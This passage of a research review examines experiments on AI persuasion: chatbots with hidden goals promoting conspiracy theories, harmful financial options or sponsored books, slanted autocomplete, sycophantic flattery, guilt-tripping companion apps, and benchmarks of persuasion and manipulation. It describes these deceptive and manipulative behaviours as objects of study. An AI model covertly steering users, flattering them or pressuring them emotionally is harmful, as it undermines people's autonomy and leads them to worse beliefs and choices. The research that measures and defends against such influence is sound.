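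The accuracy instruction cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds but left the arguments against conspiracy theories about as effective as before. In roughly 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to, often because it ended up arguing against the theory while setting out accurate information. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it raised belief by about 7.6 points, 64% of the ordinary model's 11.9. Costello and colleagues say the instruction worked largely through the failures, but this 4.3-point difference suggests that weaker arguments account for a little over half of the total reduction of 7.3 points. The calculation is rough, because the model may have refused to promote the least plausible theories.

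The result also bears on whether falsehoods persuade. In the UK experiments on political issues, telling a model to fabricate information did not detectably increase its influence. Here the share of clearly false claims in favour of the theory fell from 23% to 6%, and the model became much less persuasive. The two results may be compatible, because a model can find plenty of true material for either side of a tax debate but probably runs out sooner when defending a false conspiracy theory. The comparison is between separately recruited groups, so it is weaker than a randomised one.

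Accurate claims could still mislead people. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations under the accuracy instruction, belief in the theory rose by about 5 points. Costello and colleagues call this "paltering", the use of true statements to create a false impression.

After the first experiment, the researchers told participants whose model had promoted a theory that it might have used false information. These participants then talked to a second model that rebutted the false claims. Their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points lower than before the experiment. The correction also more than undid the effect of the ordinary GPT-4o. In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave the same kind of correction to people whose model had argued against a theory, and those people kept their lower belief. This suggests that people don't just believe whichever chatbot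 they spoke to last. However, participants received the correction within minutes, and people who talk to a dishonest chatbot in ordinary life are unlikely to receive one at all.

People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. The share who would post in support of a theory fell by about 24 percentage points when the AI argued against it, but rose by under 9 points when Claude or Grok argued for it, and neither rise was clearly different from zero. So a conversation that harms someone's beliefs may do less harm to the people around them.

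### Options that are worse for the person

In many conversations, the important question is whether the person makes a good choice. Anne Barnhill's definition of manipulation includes a condition about the target's self-interest, and two experiments have tried to measure something similar.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical financial or emotional problems. Each problem had one option that the researchers considered best and three they considered harmful. In the financial problems, the harmful options were a product that didn't exist, an excessive one and one that would make the buyer dependent on it. Participants rated the options before and after talking to one of three AI agents. The neutral agent tried to benefit the user, the second had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, and the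 third had the same hidden goal and a list of psychological tactics.

| Agent | Moved to a harmful option, financial | Moved to a harmful option, emotional |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

(The paper's abstract gives slightly different financial figures, 35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the agent with only a hidden goal.) People who talked to the neutral agent also moved to the best option far more often, in 31.7% of financial cases compared with about 5% for the other two agents.

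Giving the agent a list of tactics made almost no difference to how often people chose badly. The agent without the list could have used some of the same tactics on its own, so this result doesn't show that tactics are ineffective. Most participants did not appear to notice the agent's hidden goal. In the financial problems, 87% of those who talked to the agent with only a hidden goal found it helpful, and 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked. For the agent that also had the list of tactics, 29% mentioned such signs.

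The researchers' judgement about which option is best is fairly reliable for a fictional product, but less so for the emotional problems, where they counted venting as harmful and active coping as best. Someone who has just quarrelled with her sister might reasonably want to complain to a friend before trying to resolve the quarrel.

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, studied more ordinary requests for advice, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness. Their dataset, PUPPET, contains conversations between GPT-4o and 1,035 people in the US and the UK. The model had a harmful hidden goal, a prosocial one or none, and in half of the conditions it also had personal information about the participant. A harmful goal might be to encourage unnecessary spending, while the matching prosocial goal might be to point out cheaper options. Participants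 rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

Participants' beliefs moved by about 16 points on average. This is the absolute change, which counts rises and falls equally, so it includes improvements and careless use of the slider. The evidence on direction is more relevant. When the model had a harmful goal, participants had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief, although the paper doesn't name the comparison group.

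But some of these beliefs are not obviously harmful. One statement was that AI tools in education can be beneficial for learning, and another was that AI can provide emotional or mental health support. Someone who comes to agree with either may have learned something. The statement that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments, is a better test, though the harm would still depend on how much money the person could afford to lose.

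The prosocial conditions help separate a bad process from a bad outcome. Two trained annotators rated a sample of conversations for manipulation, and their scores almost perfectly distinguished conversations with a hidden goal from those without one, even though half of the hidden goals were meant to help the user. These ratings fit the covert account of manipulation better than one that requires harm. The evidence is only suggestive, because the sample had 17 conversations and the annotators agreed only moderately.

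Shen and colleagues also scored every conversation with prompts from four earlier projects on detecting manipulation and unethical persuasion. Only one of the nine scores, a general rating of persuasiveness, was related to how far beliefs moved, and the correlation was weak (0.14). They conclude that safety work should shift from detecting tactics towards measuring changes in belief. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the changes they measured also include cases where people changed their minds for good reasons, and a detector of manipulative tactics shouldn't be expected to predict those. A fairer test would compare the scores with movement towards harmful beliefs only.

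### What people would think after careful reflection

The philosopher Christian Tarsney has proposed a standard that depends less on the experimenter's own opinions. He counts influence as deceptive or manipulative if it leads people away from what they would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. These are roughly conditions better than everyday ones but still possible for real people, such as having the relevant information and enough time to consider it. The definition doesn't refer to intentions, so it applies easily to software.

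An experimenter could test whether a chatbot leads people away from their considered views by randomly dividing people into three groups, each with average support of 50 out of 100 for charging drivers to enter a city centre. Suppose the first group talks to a chatbot and ends at 62, the second does a neutral task and stays at 50, and the third spends a weekend with balanced information and speakers from both sides and ends at 42. The chatbot raised support by 12 points and the weekend of reflection lowered it by 8, so on average the chatbot led people away from their considered view. If the third group had ended at 60, the chatbot would seem to have brought people more quickly to about the view they would have reached anyway.

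The experimenter might add a fourth group that talks to the chatbot and then has the same weekend. If this group also ended at 42, reflection would have removed the chatbot's influence. If it ended at 55, the experimenter would have to decide which group's final view people would really endorse, and Tarsney's definition, stated this briefly, doesn't settle that. The test also compares only averages, so it can't show that the chatbot misled a particular person.

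*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) comes close to this design. The experiment draws on deliberative polls, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin. Organisers poll a random sample of citizens on a set of proposals, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the proposals in small groups and question competing experts, and then poll them again. Hewitt and colleagues took the results of four such polls from 2019 to 2023, which covered 65 proposals on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and chatbots. They then had 4,088 Americans discuss the same proposals with one of six LLMs, or discuss travel in the control group. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade, and the conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

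Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain it after conversations with the LLMs. This association was statistically significant for both the political questions and the questions about chatbots, held across political parties, and was absent in the control group. The researchers call this result a prima facie case that LLMs influence people in ways broadly consistent with informed deliberation.

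However, a correlation can be high even when an LLM's effects differ greatly from those of deliberation. Suppose that deliberation changes support for three proposals by +1.0, +0.5 and −0.5 on a 10-point scale, and an LLM changes it by +3.0, +2.5 and +1.5. The correlation is perfect because each of the LLM's effects is exactly 2 points higher, yet the LLM moves people much too far on the first two proposals and in the wrong direction on the third. Researchers who use deliberation as a standard should also report the size of the gap for each proposal.

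Another important difference is that deliberation in the polls reduced the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points, while the conversations with LLMs didn't detectably reduce it. Perhaps people moderate their views when they meet someone who disagrees with them, and talking to a polite chatbot doesn't have the same effect. Hewitt and colleagues accept that an LLM could lead people to the same views through a different psychological process, and they advise developers not to train models to match the benchmark.

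### How far the evidence should move someone

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, sets a more exact standard for factual claims. It specifies how confident a person should be in a claim after seeing new evidence, given how confident she was before. In its simplest form, the rule gives the new odds as the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

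Suppose Ana thinks there is a 50% chance that a second-hand laptop has a faulty battery. A chatbot that wants to sell her a replacement tells her that the battery failed a diagnostic test that 60% of faulty batteries and 20% of good ones fail. The likelihood ratio is 60/20 = 3, so her odds should rise from 1:1 to 3:1, which is 75% confidence. If the chatbot also uses alarming language and she ends up 90% confident, her confidence has risen by 40 percentage points, but the evidence justifies a rise of only 25. The evidence would need a likelihood ratio of 9 to justify 90% confidence.

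The warranted shift depends on where people start, even when they all see the same test result.

| Belief before | Warranted belief after | Warranted shift |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43% | 23 points |
| 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| 90% | 96% | 6 points |

An average shift of 15 points could be too small for one group and far too large for another, so a researcher has to calculate the warranted belief for each participant and then average the differences between those beliefs and the participants' final views.

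People are often poor at reasoning with probabilities, so the experiment also needs a group that reads the test result in plain words. If that group reaches 82% on average and the chatbot's group reaches 90%, then 7 of the 15 points above the warranted 75% are ordinary human error and the other 8 are due to the chatbot. The researcher could then test which tactics cause those 8 points. The chatbot might, for example, accurately describe the same failed test three times in different words. If Ana treated these as three independent tests, her odds would be 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1 and she would be 96% confident.

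None of the teams above calculated a warranted belief for their participants, and it is unclear whether anyone has used Bayes' rule as the standard in an experiment on LLM persuasion. The main obstacle is that the experimenter must know the likelihood ratio, which is easy with an invented battery test but nearly impossible with the mixture of studies, anecdotes and expert opinion in a real conversation about immigration.

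Researchers also have to choose which evidence counts. If the chatbot made up the failed test, Ana's move to 75% would still meet the Bayesian standard, because it was the right response to what she had been told. So the comparison can detect influence that distorts how people weigh evidence, such as repetition or fear, but detecting false evidence also requires a fact-check.

### Inferring the means from the outcome

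If people end up with worse views or choices, that is some evidence that the persuader used bad means. El-Sayed and colleagues expect successful persuasion to be harmful more often when it uses deception, and the results of Sabour and colleagues can be used to estimate roughly how strong this evidence is. In their financial problems, people moved to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the hidden-goal agent and 28.3% with the neutral one, a likelihood ratio of about 2.2. If half of all shopping assistants had a hidden harmful goal, there would be a 68% chance that someone who moved to a harmful option had talked to one of them. If only one in twenty did, the chance would be about 10%.

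One bad choice is therefore weak evidence about a conversation. A pattern across thousands of users is much stronger evidence about an assistant, since chance can't explain a rate of bad choices twice as high as its competitors'. But an incompetent assistant could produce the same pattern as one built to deceive, for example if it sincerely recommended the wrong products because its developers had trained it on outdated reviews.

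Jones and Bergen mark this difference by using "strategic deception" only for systems that can produce the truth but produce falsehoods when given an instruction or incentive to do so. On most accounts, only strategic deception resembles what people ordinarily mean by manipulation. In both cases, the user may believe something false and act on it. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would have to check whether the assistant's errors favour the company that owns it.

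A persuader can also manipulate people into believing something true, so a correct final view doesn't show that the persuader was honest. A quiz taker who chooses Canberra because her partner lied about growing up there has a true belief for a bad reason. If the same partner then tells her that Toronto is the capital of Canada, she has no way to notice that this answer is wrong, whereas someone who had learned how to recognise a good reason might. A study can't detect this problem with a single question, but it could with a series of questions in which the persuader is sometimes wrong. Liu and colleagues came close to this design by mixing right and wrong advice within each quiz.

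A stronger experiment would vary the method of persuasion separately from the truth of the claim. One persuader would argue for a true claim with sound evidence, and another would argue for the same claim with invented evidence. Two more would argue for a false claim, one using whatever real evidence there was and the other using invented evidence. Comparing how well invented evidence worked for the two claims would test whether it meets Moti Gorin's requirement that a means of influence reliably track reasons. The experiment could also show whether people who came to believe the true claim because of invented evidence gave it up more easily when challenged than people persuaded by sound evidence.

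### Questions without an agreed answer

All these standards are easiest to apply to factual questions. Nobody has a correct answer to compare with a person's view on assisted dying, and Bayes' rule can't determine how much weight to give to liberty or the protection of vulnerable people.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that people who disagree about the answer may still agree on a fair procedure for reaching one. That is plausible for ranked-choice voting and emission targets, but less so for questions tied to people's religion or identity, and they note that deliberation has a depolarising effect on complex policies more than on symbolic issues. Somebody also has to choose the experts and write the balanced materials, and opponents of assisted dying might reasonably object if the organisers presented it mainly as a question of medical safeguards. Even a fair poll wouldn't show that a person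 whose final view differed from its result had reasoned badly.

Researchers can sometimes separate the factual parts of a question from the value judgments. In the debate on charging drivers, they could measure what people believe about the effects on traffic, air quality and shop takings, and compare those beliefs with the results from cities that already charge. If a chatbot had changed people's support by giving them false beliefs about shop takings, the researchers could detect it. But if people's factual beliefs stayed the same and they came to care more about clean air than about the cost to commuters, the researchers would have no standard for judging the change better or worse.

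## Studies of whether people notice the influence and accept it afterwards

Even when nobody can say whether a person's new opinion is better than the old one, researchers can ask what she noticed and whether she stands by the new opinion. This evidence matters most on the covert-influence account, which holds that influence is manipulative only if the target is unaware of it. Researchers have asked such questions in several experiments since 2023, but the results are hard to compare, partly because a person can notice at least four different things.

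### Four things a person might notice

Suppose Tom asks his bank's chatbot whether to take a fixed or a variable mortgage. The bank earns more from fixed mortgages and has instructed the chatbot to recommend them. The chatbot describes the fixed mortgage warmly and at length, and gives the variable one a single flat sentence with a warning attached. Tom had been leaning towards the variable mortgage, but he chooses the fixed one. He might be aware of:

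- the source, which is an AI;
- its goal, which is to get him to choose the fixed mortgage;
- its tactic, which is the lopsided description;
- his own change of mind, including the fact that the conversation caused it.

Tom can know some of these things without knowing the others. He surely knows he is talking to an AI, and he may guess what the bank wants, as most people do with a salesman, but still not notice that the description is one-sided. He may also notice this and wrongly think it had no effect on him.

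Testing the covert-influence account mainly requires evidence about whether people notice the tactic and its effect on their own decisions. Whether they know the source hardly matters, because a human adviser could hide the same tactic. Whether they know the goal matters more if, as some philosophers think, manipulators hide their intentions rather than their methods. Jones and Bergen add that manipulated people who notice any change in themselves find on reflection that they can't understand their own motives. Researchers can look for this only in participants who know that their minds have changed.

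### Writing assistants with a built-in slant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had a GPT-3 writing assistant that suggested text whenever they paused, which they could accept word by word. Hidden instructions made the assistant favour social media in one group and criticise it in another.

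In a survey afterwards, 45% of people whose assistant favoured social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. The researchers then asked the assisted writers whether the suggestions had been "balanced and reasonable". Only 10% of those whose assistant agreed with them noticed the imbalance, compared with 30% of those whose assistant disagreed with them. About 34% of the first group and 20% of the second said the assistant had inspired or changed their thinking and argument.

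Jakesch and colleagues conclude that people were often unaware of both the assistant's slant and its influence on them. The evidence on the slant is fairly good, although the question combined reasonableness with balance, and suggestions can be reasonable without being balanced. The evidence on influence is weaker, because most of the people who denied that the assistant had changed their minds may have been right. A gap between 35% and 45% could arise if only ten people in every hundred changed their answer. The researchers didn't ask for opinions before the writing task, so they couldn't check whose opinions had changed.

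The researchers asked people at the end to recall their original views, and the assistant had affected these answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation. If people's memory of their old view shifts in the same direction as their current view, they will underestimate how much they have changed.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and five colleagues, including Jakesch, have since run two more experiments on autocomplete. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 1,485 people in one of them wrote about standardised testing in schools. Slanted suggestions moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, compared with writing unaided. Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions moved less, so the information in the suggestions probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Even the roughly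 30% of assisted writers who accepted none of the suggested words moved towards the AI's position.

In the other experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance, so they didn't have to rely on people's memory of their earlier views. Warning some of them about the slant before they wrote, or telling others about it immediately afterwards, did not reduce the shift in opinion. Roughly three-quarters of the people with AI support called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them.

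These warnings made people aware of the slant, which is closest to the goal in the list above, but not of the tactic. Nobody could have disclosed the tactic, because the researchers don't know what it is. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or just have the AI's side fresher in their minds.

### Knowing that the persuader is an AI

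Awareness of a message's source is the easiest kind of awareness to create and appears to make the least difference. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which people read policy messages that carried an AI label, a human label or no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Although 94.6% of people believed the labels, the labels had no significant effect on how far opinions moved.

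The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) lists some studies in which labels mattered more. In one, people rated arguments with an AI label significantly less persuasive than identical arguments with a human label. But these ratings don't show whether people's opinions changed.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested labels in live conversation. About 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that used the information prompt from the 2025 UK experiments to argue for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. Opinions moved by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label that stayed visible throughout the chat. At least 98% of people in every group knew that they had talked to an AI, so the label gave them almost no new information. Of the people without a label, 29.5%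 remembered seeing one.

The researchers timed this experiment for the week before Article 50 of the EU AI Act began to apply, on 2 August 2026. The article requires chatbot providers to ensure that users know they are interacting with an AI. This rule probably does very little against covert influence, though it may be good for other reasons.

### Knowing what the persuader wants

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's remaining group saw the same label and also the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method of using facts and evidence, and the order to conceal its goal. This group's opinions moved by only 6.3 points. The chatbot's instructions were identical in all three groups, so the disclosure caused the difference. Learning that a chatbot has orders to hide something would put most people on their guard, but the experiment can't separate the effect of disclosing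 the concealment from the effects of disclosing the goal and the method.

The lost half of the effect may have come from manipulation, since one-sided facts should carry less weight with a listener who knows how the speaker chose them. But people may also resist simply because someone is trying to persuade them, and reject good evidence along with bad.

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued for views that academic economists broadly share, under instructions not to fabricate evidence or deceive. It persuaded people less when they perceived it as politically biased. The people who discounted its arguments ended up further from expert opinion.

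Disclosing the goal made much less difference when people were choosing a book. For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) randomly chose a fifth of the books in a large catalogue to be sponsored, then had 2,012 American e-book readers pick a title from it. The last column of the table gives the share of the books people named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

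| How people chose | Picked a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books ranked first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them unnoticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

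The share of people who picked a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but this difference could be due to chance. The standard errors are compatible with anything from a cut of about 12 points to a rise of about one point. The comparison also isn't strictly randomised, because the labelled group was recruited separately and took part about two weeks after the unlabelled one. Still, even a 12-point cut would leave most of the chatbot's influence intact.

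Detection accuracy was only 35.1% among people who had seen a "Sponsored" label on every promoted book. Salvi and colleagues suspect that these people knew which books the seller wanted to sell but didn't connect the labels to the way the chatbot was arguing, and so took its descriptions at face value.

### Knowing how the persuasion works

The chatbots in the book experiment wrote 67 more words about each sponsored book than about the others when they had free rein, and added caveats to the unsponsored ones. Caveats and flat descriptions of the competing books were the two strongest predictors of people choosing a sponsored book. These are associations, since the researchers didn't randomise the tactics. Still, a label on the promoted book would not draw anyone's attention to what the chatbot had left out about the rest.

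Two other experiments disclosed a tactic directly. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. They had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o that took the user's side. Some saw a banner above the chat saying that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A stronger banner added that this behavior harms people's relationships and well-being.

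Both banners slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their sense that it was objective. Neither detectably reduced people's belief that they had been in the right or increased their willingness to repair the relationship. The researchers compare this with flattery between people, which earlier work suggests can influence us even when we recognise it as insincere.

The paper's title is a little too strong, though, because the banners may still have had a small benefit. The researchers had decided in advance to conclude that a banner made no meaningful difference only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. For people's belief that they were in the right, the data allow improvements of up to 0.19 and 0.20 for the two banners. Everyone in the experiment also talked to the flattering chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much the chatbot influenced people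 in the first place.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had much more success with specific warnings in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. They built an interface that identifies the manipulative tactics in a chatbot's replies, highlights the words involved and explains the hidden incentive behind the tactics. In their study, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. The beliefs of people who had the interface moved 78% less towards that goal than the beliefs of people without it.

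In a pilot with 12 people, one participant said the tags under each message gave a name to "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". The participant seems to have sensed the chatbot's goal without recognizing its tactics. Pilot participants mostly ignored a side panel that listed every tactic used so far, because it held too much information. Some saw through the early version of the chatbot without any help, so the researchers made the final version subtler.

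The 78% figure supports the view that people can resist a tactic when they see it at work, but it has the serious weakness that every participant talked to a chatbot with a harmful goal, so nobody saw similar tags on honest advice. People might distrust any message that carries an official-looking accusation, or report less change because they can tell what the researchers hope for. Smith and colleagues worry about interfaces that encourage indiscriminate distrust. An experiment with false tags on an honest chatbot would show how much of the 78% comes from such distrust.

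### Ratings of how manipulative a chatbot seemed

Some researchers ask people how manipulative the chatbot was. Shen and colleagues asked this on a seven-point scale and explained that "manipulative" meant that the partner "had a hidden incentive they were trying to push you towards". This definition makes the question about the chatbot's goal, so someone who spotted an anchor price but assumed the chatbot meant well should give a low rating. Shen and colleagues also asked people to describe in their own words whether their view had shifted and what had influenced it, which comes closer to the evidence needed to apply the covert-influence account.

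Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results show a deeper problem with such ratings. People who had read the chatbot's instructions rated the conversation 0.62 points more manipulative, on a seven-point scale, than people who had seen only the label. But reading the instructions also made the influence less covert. On the covert-influence account, the people most likely to be manipulated were those who saw only the label and didn't know the chatbot's goal, and they gave the lower ratings. A skilled covert manipulator should therefore receive low ratings for manipulation.

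Some evidence for unawareness is even more indirect. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated a chatbot that pushed them towards immoral views and a control chatbot as about equally likeable and convincing. The researchers took this as a sign that the participants weren't aware of the influence, but it is weak evidence, because a person can notice that a chatbot is pushing a view and like it just as much.

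The table shows which kinds of awareness the main studies covered.

| Study | What researchers disclosed | What they asked about |
|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | Nothing about the slant | Slant; own change |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues, as Dolan reports | Slant, to some people | Slant; own change |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Source; goal and tactic, to one group | Source; attempt to persuade |
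| Salvi and colleagues, on books | Goal, to one group | Goal |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Source; tactic in general terms, to two groups | Trust and objectivity |
| Smith and colleagues | Goal and tactic, to one group | Bias and intentions |
| Shen and colleagues | Nothing about the goal | Goal; own change |

People's reports of their own changes of mind deserve particular caution. Ibrahim and colleagues mention the third-person effect, in which people accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. In the writing-assistant study, people whose assistant agreed with them were more likely to say it had influenced them, perhaps because they saw nothing embarrassing in that. A person's feeling that she wasn't manipulated is therefore weak evidence. Her feeling that she was is not conclusive either, since she may want an excuse for a choice she regrets.

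### Whether the new opinion survives disclosure

A more promising approach is to tell people afterwards how someone influenced them and see whether they change their minds again. If Tom learns everything about the bank's chatbot and still wants the fixed mortgage, it seems harder to say the bank manipulated him.

The book experiment came closest to testing whether people accept the influence once they know about it. After choosing, people could keep their book or take $1 instead, and between 30% and 39% kept the book, depending on the group. The researchers then revealed which books they had promoted and offered the same choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups whose chatbot had actively promoted books, and by an insignificant 1.2 points in the search-engine group. If about 35% first kept their book, roughly one in seven of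 them then gave it up. Salvi and colleagues interpret the small drop as a sign of genuine conviction.

There are other explanations. People could swap the book for a dollar but couldn't go back and choose a different book, so keeping it shows only that they preferred it to a dollar. About two-thirds of people took the dollar even though the books cost $7.40 on average, which suggests that most didn't care much about their choice. Someone who barely wants either book is easy to steer and has little reason to reconsider afterwards.

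In the autocomplete experiments, too, telling people right after they wrote that the suggestions were slanted didn't reduce the shift in their opinions. They may have endorsed their new views, or they may have kept them because people tend to stay with a view they have just written down. They may also have believed the researchers but assumed that the suggestions had influenced somebody else, and so seen nothing to correct.

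In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot secretly adapted to people's physiological signals, and the researchers disclosed this halfway through the session. People rated the chatbot as less persuasive after that, but the amount their attitudes shifted didn't detectably change. The disclosure always came at the midpoint, so tiredness or practice could explain the lower ratings.

When Costello and colleagues corrected people whose chatbot had promoted a conspiracy theory, their belief in the theory fell below its starting point. But the correction also rebutted the false claims, so people had new evidence about the theory as well as about the chatbot.

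### A disclose-and-reconsider experiment

A better experiment would separate endorsement from inertia and resentment. Suppose an experimenter invents two mortgages, one fixed-rate and one variable-rate, so that she knows every fact about them. She recruits people who have no strong preference. They rate their leaning from 0 (certainly variable) to 100 (certainly fixed), and the average is 50.

Each person then talks to one of two chatbots that recommend the fixed mortgage. The plain chatbot gives the main reason, that the repayments can't rise, and describes both mortgages with equal care. The slanted chatbot gives the same reason but describes the variable mortgage as Tom's bank did. Suppose the average rises to 62 with either chatbot.

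The experimenter then shows a few people their transcript and asks them to find anything that might have influenced them. If most of them find the lopsided description in a minute or two, the influence hardly counts as covert. Everyone else reads either a text about the history of mortgages or an equally long, truthful account of the chatbot's goal and method, with the relevant passages marked. They then rate their leaning again.

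Another group reads the truthful account and then learns that the terms have changed, so that repayments on the variable mortgage can't rise either. This removes the reason the chatbot gave, so people who chose the fixed mortgage for that reason should return to about their original preference.

Suppose the average falls to 60 among people who read the history text, whichever chatbot they talked to. The table shows what four hypotheses predict for the others.

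| Hypothesis | Slanted chatbot, truthful account | Plain chatbot, truthful account | Slanted chatbot, account and new terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| People accept the reason and stand by it | 60 | 60 | 51 |
| The slant moved people, and they reject it | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| People stick with their latest answer | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| People resent any attempt to persuade them | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The experimenter couldn't tell endorsement from inertia, or rejection of the slant from resentment, using only the first column of numbers. She needs the new terms to make the first distinction and the plain chatbot to make the second.

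Real results would probably be a mixture. Suppose the truthful account lowers the average from 60 to 55 for the slanted chatbot and from 60 to 57 for the plain one. About 3 points of the 5-point fall would be a reaction to learning that the chatbot had a goal at all, and only the other 2 would be due to the slant. The experimenter could ask people again a week later to check that they weren't just embarrassed.

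Experimenters can use this design only if they understand the tactic well enough to explain it. They can explain a lopsided description, but they can't yet explain how autocomplete influences people.

### Open pressure

Even a perfect version of this experiment would miss influence that isn't hidden. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) reports how companion apps, which offer users a simulated friend or partner, respond when people say goodbye. Across five such apps, 37.4% of the responses contained at least one form of emotional manipulation. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, while a sixth app, Flourish, produced none. The tactics included emotionally pressuring users to reply and hinting that they would miss out by leaving.

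Suppose a woman says goodnight to her companion app, and it replies that it will be miserable without her. She knows that it is an AI trying to keep her talking, that it is using guilt, and that guilt is the reason she stays another twenty minutes. Telling her this afterwards wouldn't change her answers, because she already knew it. A researcher who measured only awareness would therefore conclude that the app hadn't manipulated her, though many people, perhaps including her, would disagree. The researcher would do better to ask whether she had wanted to stay.

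## Automated tests in which no person is persuaded

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and some would be unethical, such as testing whether a chatbot can talk volunteers into violence. Comparing fifteen models on nine tasks would also take 135 groups of participants. Many researchers therefore run tests without human participants.

Researchers can test AI persuasion without human participants in three main ways. They can have the model try to persuade a simulated target, which is another LLM playing a person, and record whether the target changes its answer. They can ask an LLM judge to score how persuasive the model's text is, with no target. They can also record whether the model tries to persuade or refuses, regardless of success. The first two methods measure efficacy, meaning how well a model persuades, and the third measures propensity, meaning how readily it tries.

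### Nine methods and fifteen models

If the tests of efficacy all measure the same ability, they should rank models in roughly the same order. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) checked this by running nine published methods on the same fifteen models, from a small Llama model to frontier systems such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. It used GPT-4.1 mini for every simulated target and GPT-4o for every LLM judge, so that these choices wouldn't cause differences between methods.

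| Method | What the model has to do | What the score depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce Meat | Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | The target's stated intentions |
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a social or political claim | The target's rating before and after |
| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant target into a harmless request | An LLM judge's rating |
| Rationale | Justify choosing one argument over another | An LLM judge's comparison with a GPT-4 text |
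| Rewrite Text | Make a human text more persuasive | A model trained on human judgements |
| False Claim | Convince the target of a false fact | The target's answer |
| MakeMePay | Play a con artist and get a donation | Dollars the target gives |
| MakeMeSay | Get the target to say a codeword without noticing | Whether the target says it and then fails to guess it |
| Mislead Debate | Argue for a wrong answer in a group of three | How far the other two adopt it |

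Dementaviciute and colleagues class the first five as rational persuasion and the last four as manipulation.

No one knows a model's true persuasiveness, so the researchers couldn't check which method was right. They could test construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after, by checking whether the methods agree. If reliable methods disagree, they can't all be measuring the same thing. Agreement wouldn't prove that the methods measure persuasion, because they might all be measuring fluency.

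The scores come in dollars, win rates and points, so the researchers compared rankings using Spearman's rank correlation. For *n* models, the correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated rankings about 0 and reversed rankings −1. If one method ranks four models 1, 2, 3, 4 and another ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3, each model's rank differs by one, so Σ*d*² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/60 = 0.6.

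The average correlation between pairs of the eight methods that proved reliable was only 0.25, and the highest was 0.73 or less. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine methods. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two methods and last on a third.

What agreement there was came mostly from small models, which most methods ranked near the bottom. The average rank correlation was 0.35 among the ten models that the researchers ran on their own machines and 0.00 among the five they accessed through a provider, which included the strongest. Five models are very few for a rank correlation, but safety policies are mainly about these models.

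### Whether the disagreement is just noise

Noisy scores can make two good methods look unrelated. To measure the noise, the researchers repeatedly split each method's items into two random halves, scored the models on each half and correlated the results, adjusting for the lower reliability of a half-length test. Eight methods had reliabilities between 0.82 and 0.99. The researchers left Mislead Debate out of most of the analysis because its reliability was only 0.74, partly because they had limited the length of its messages.

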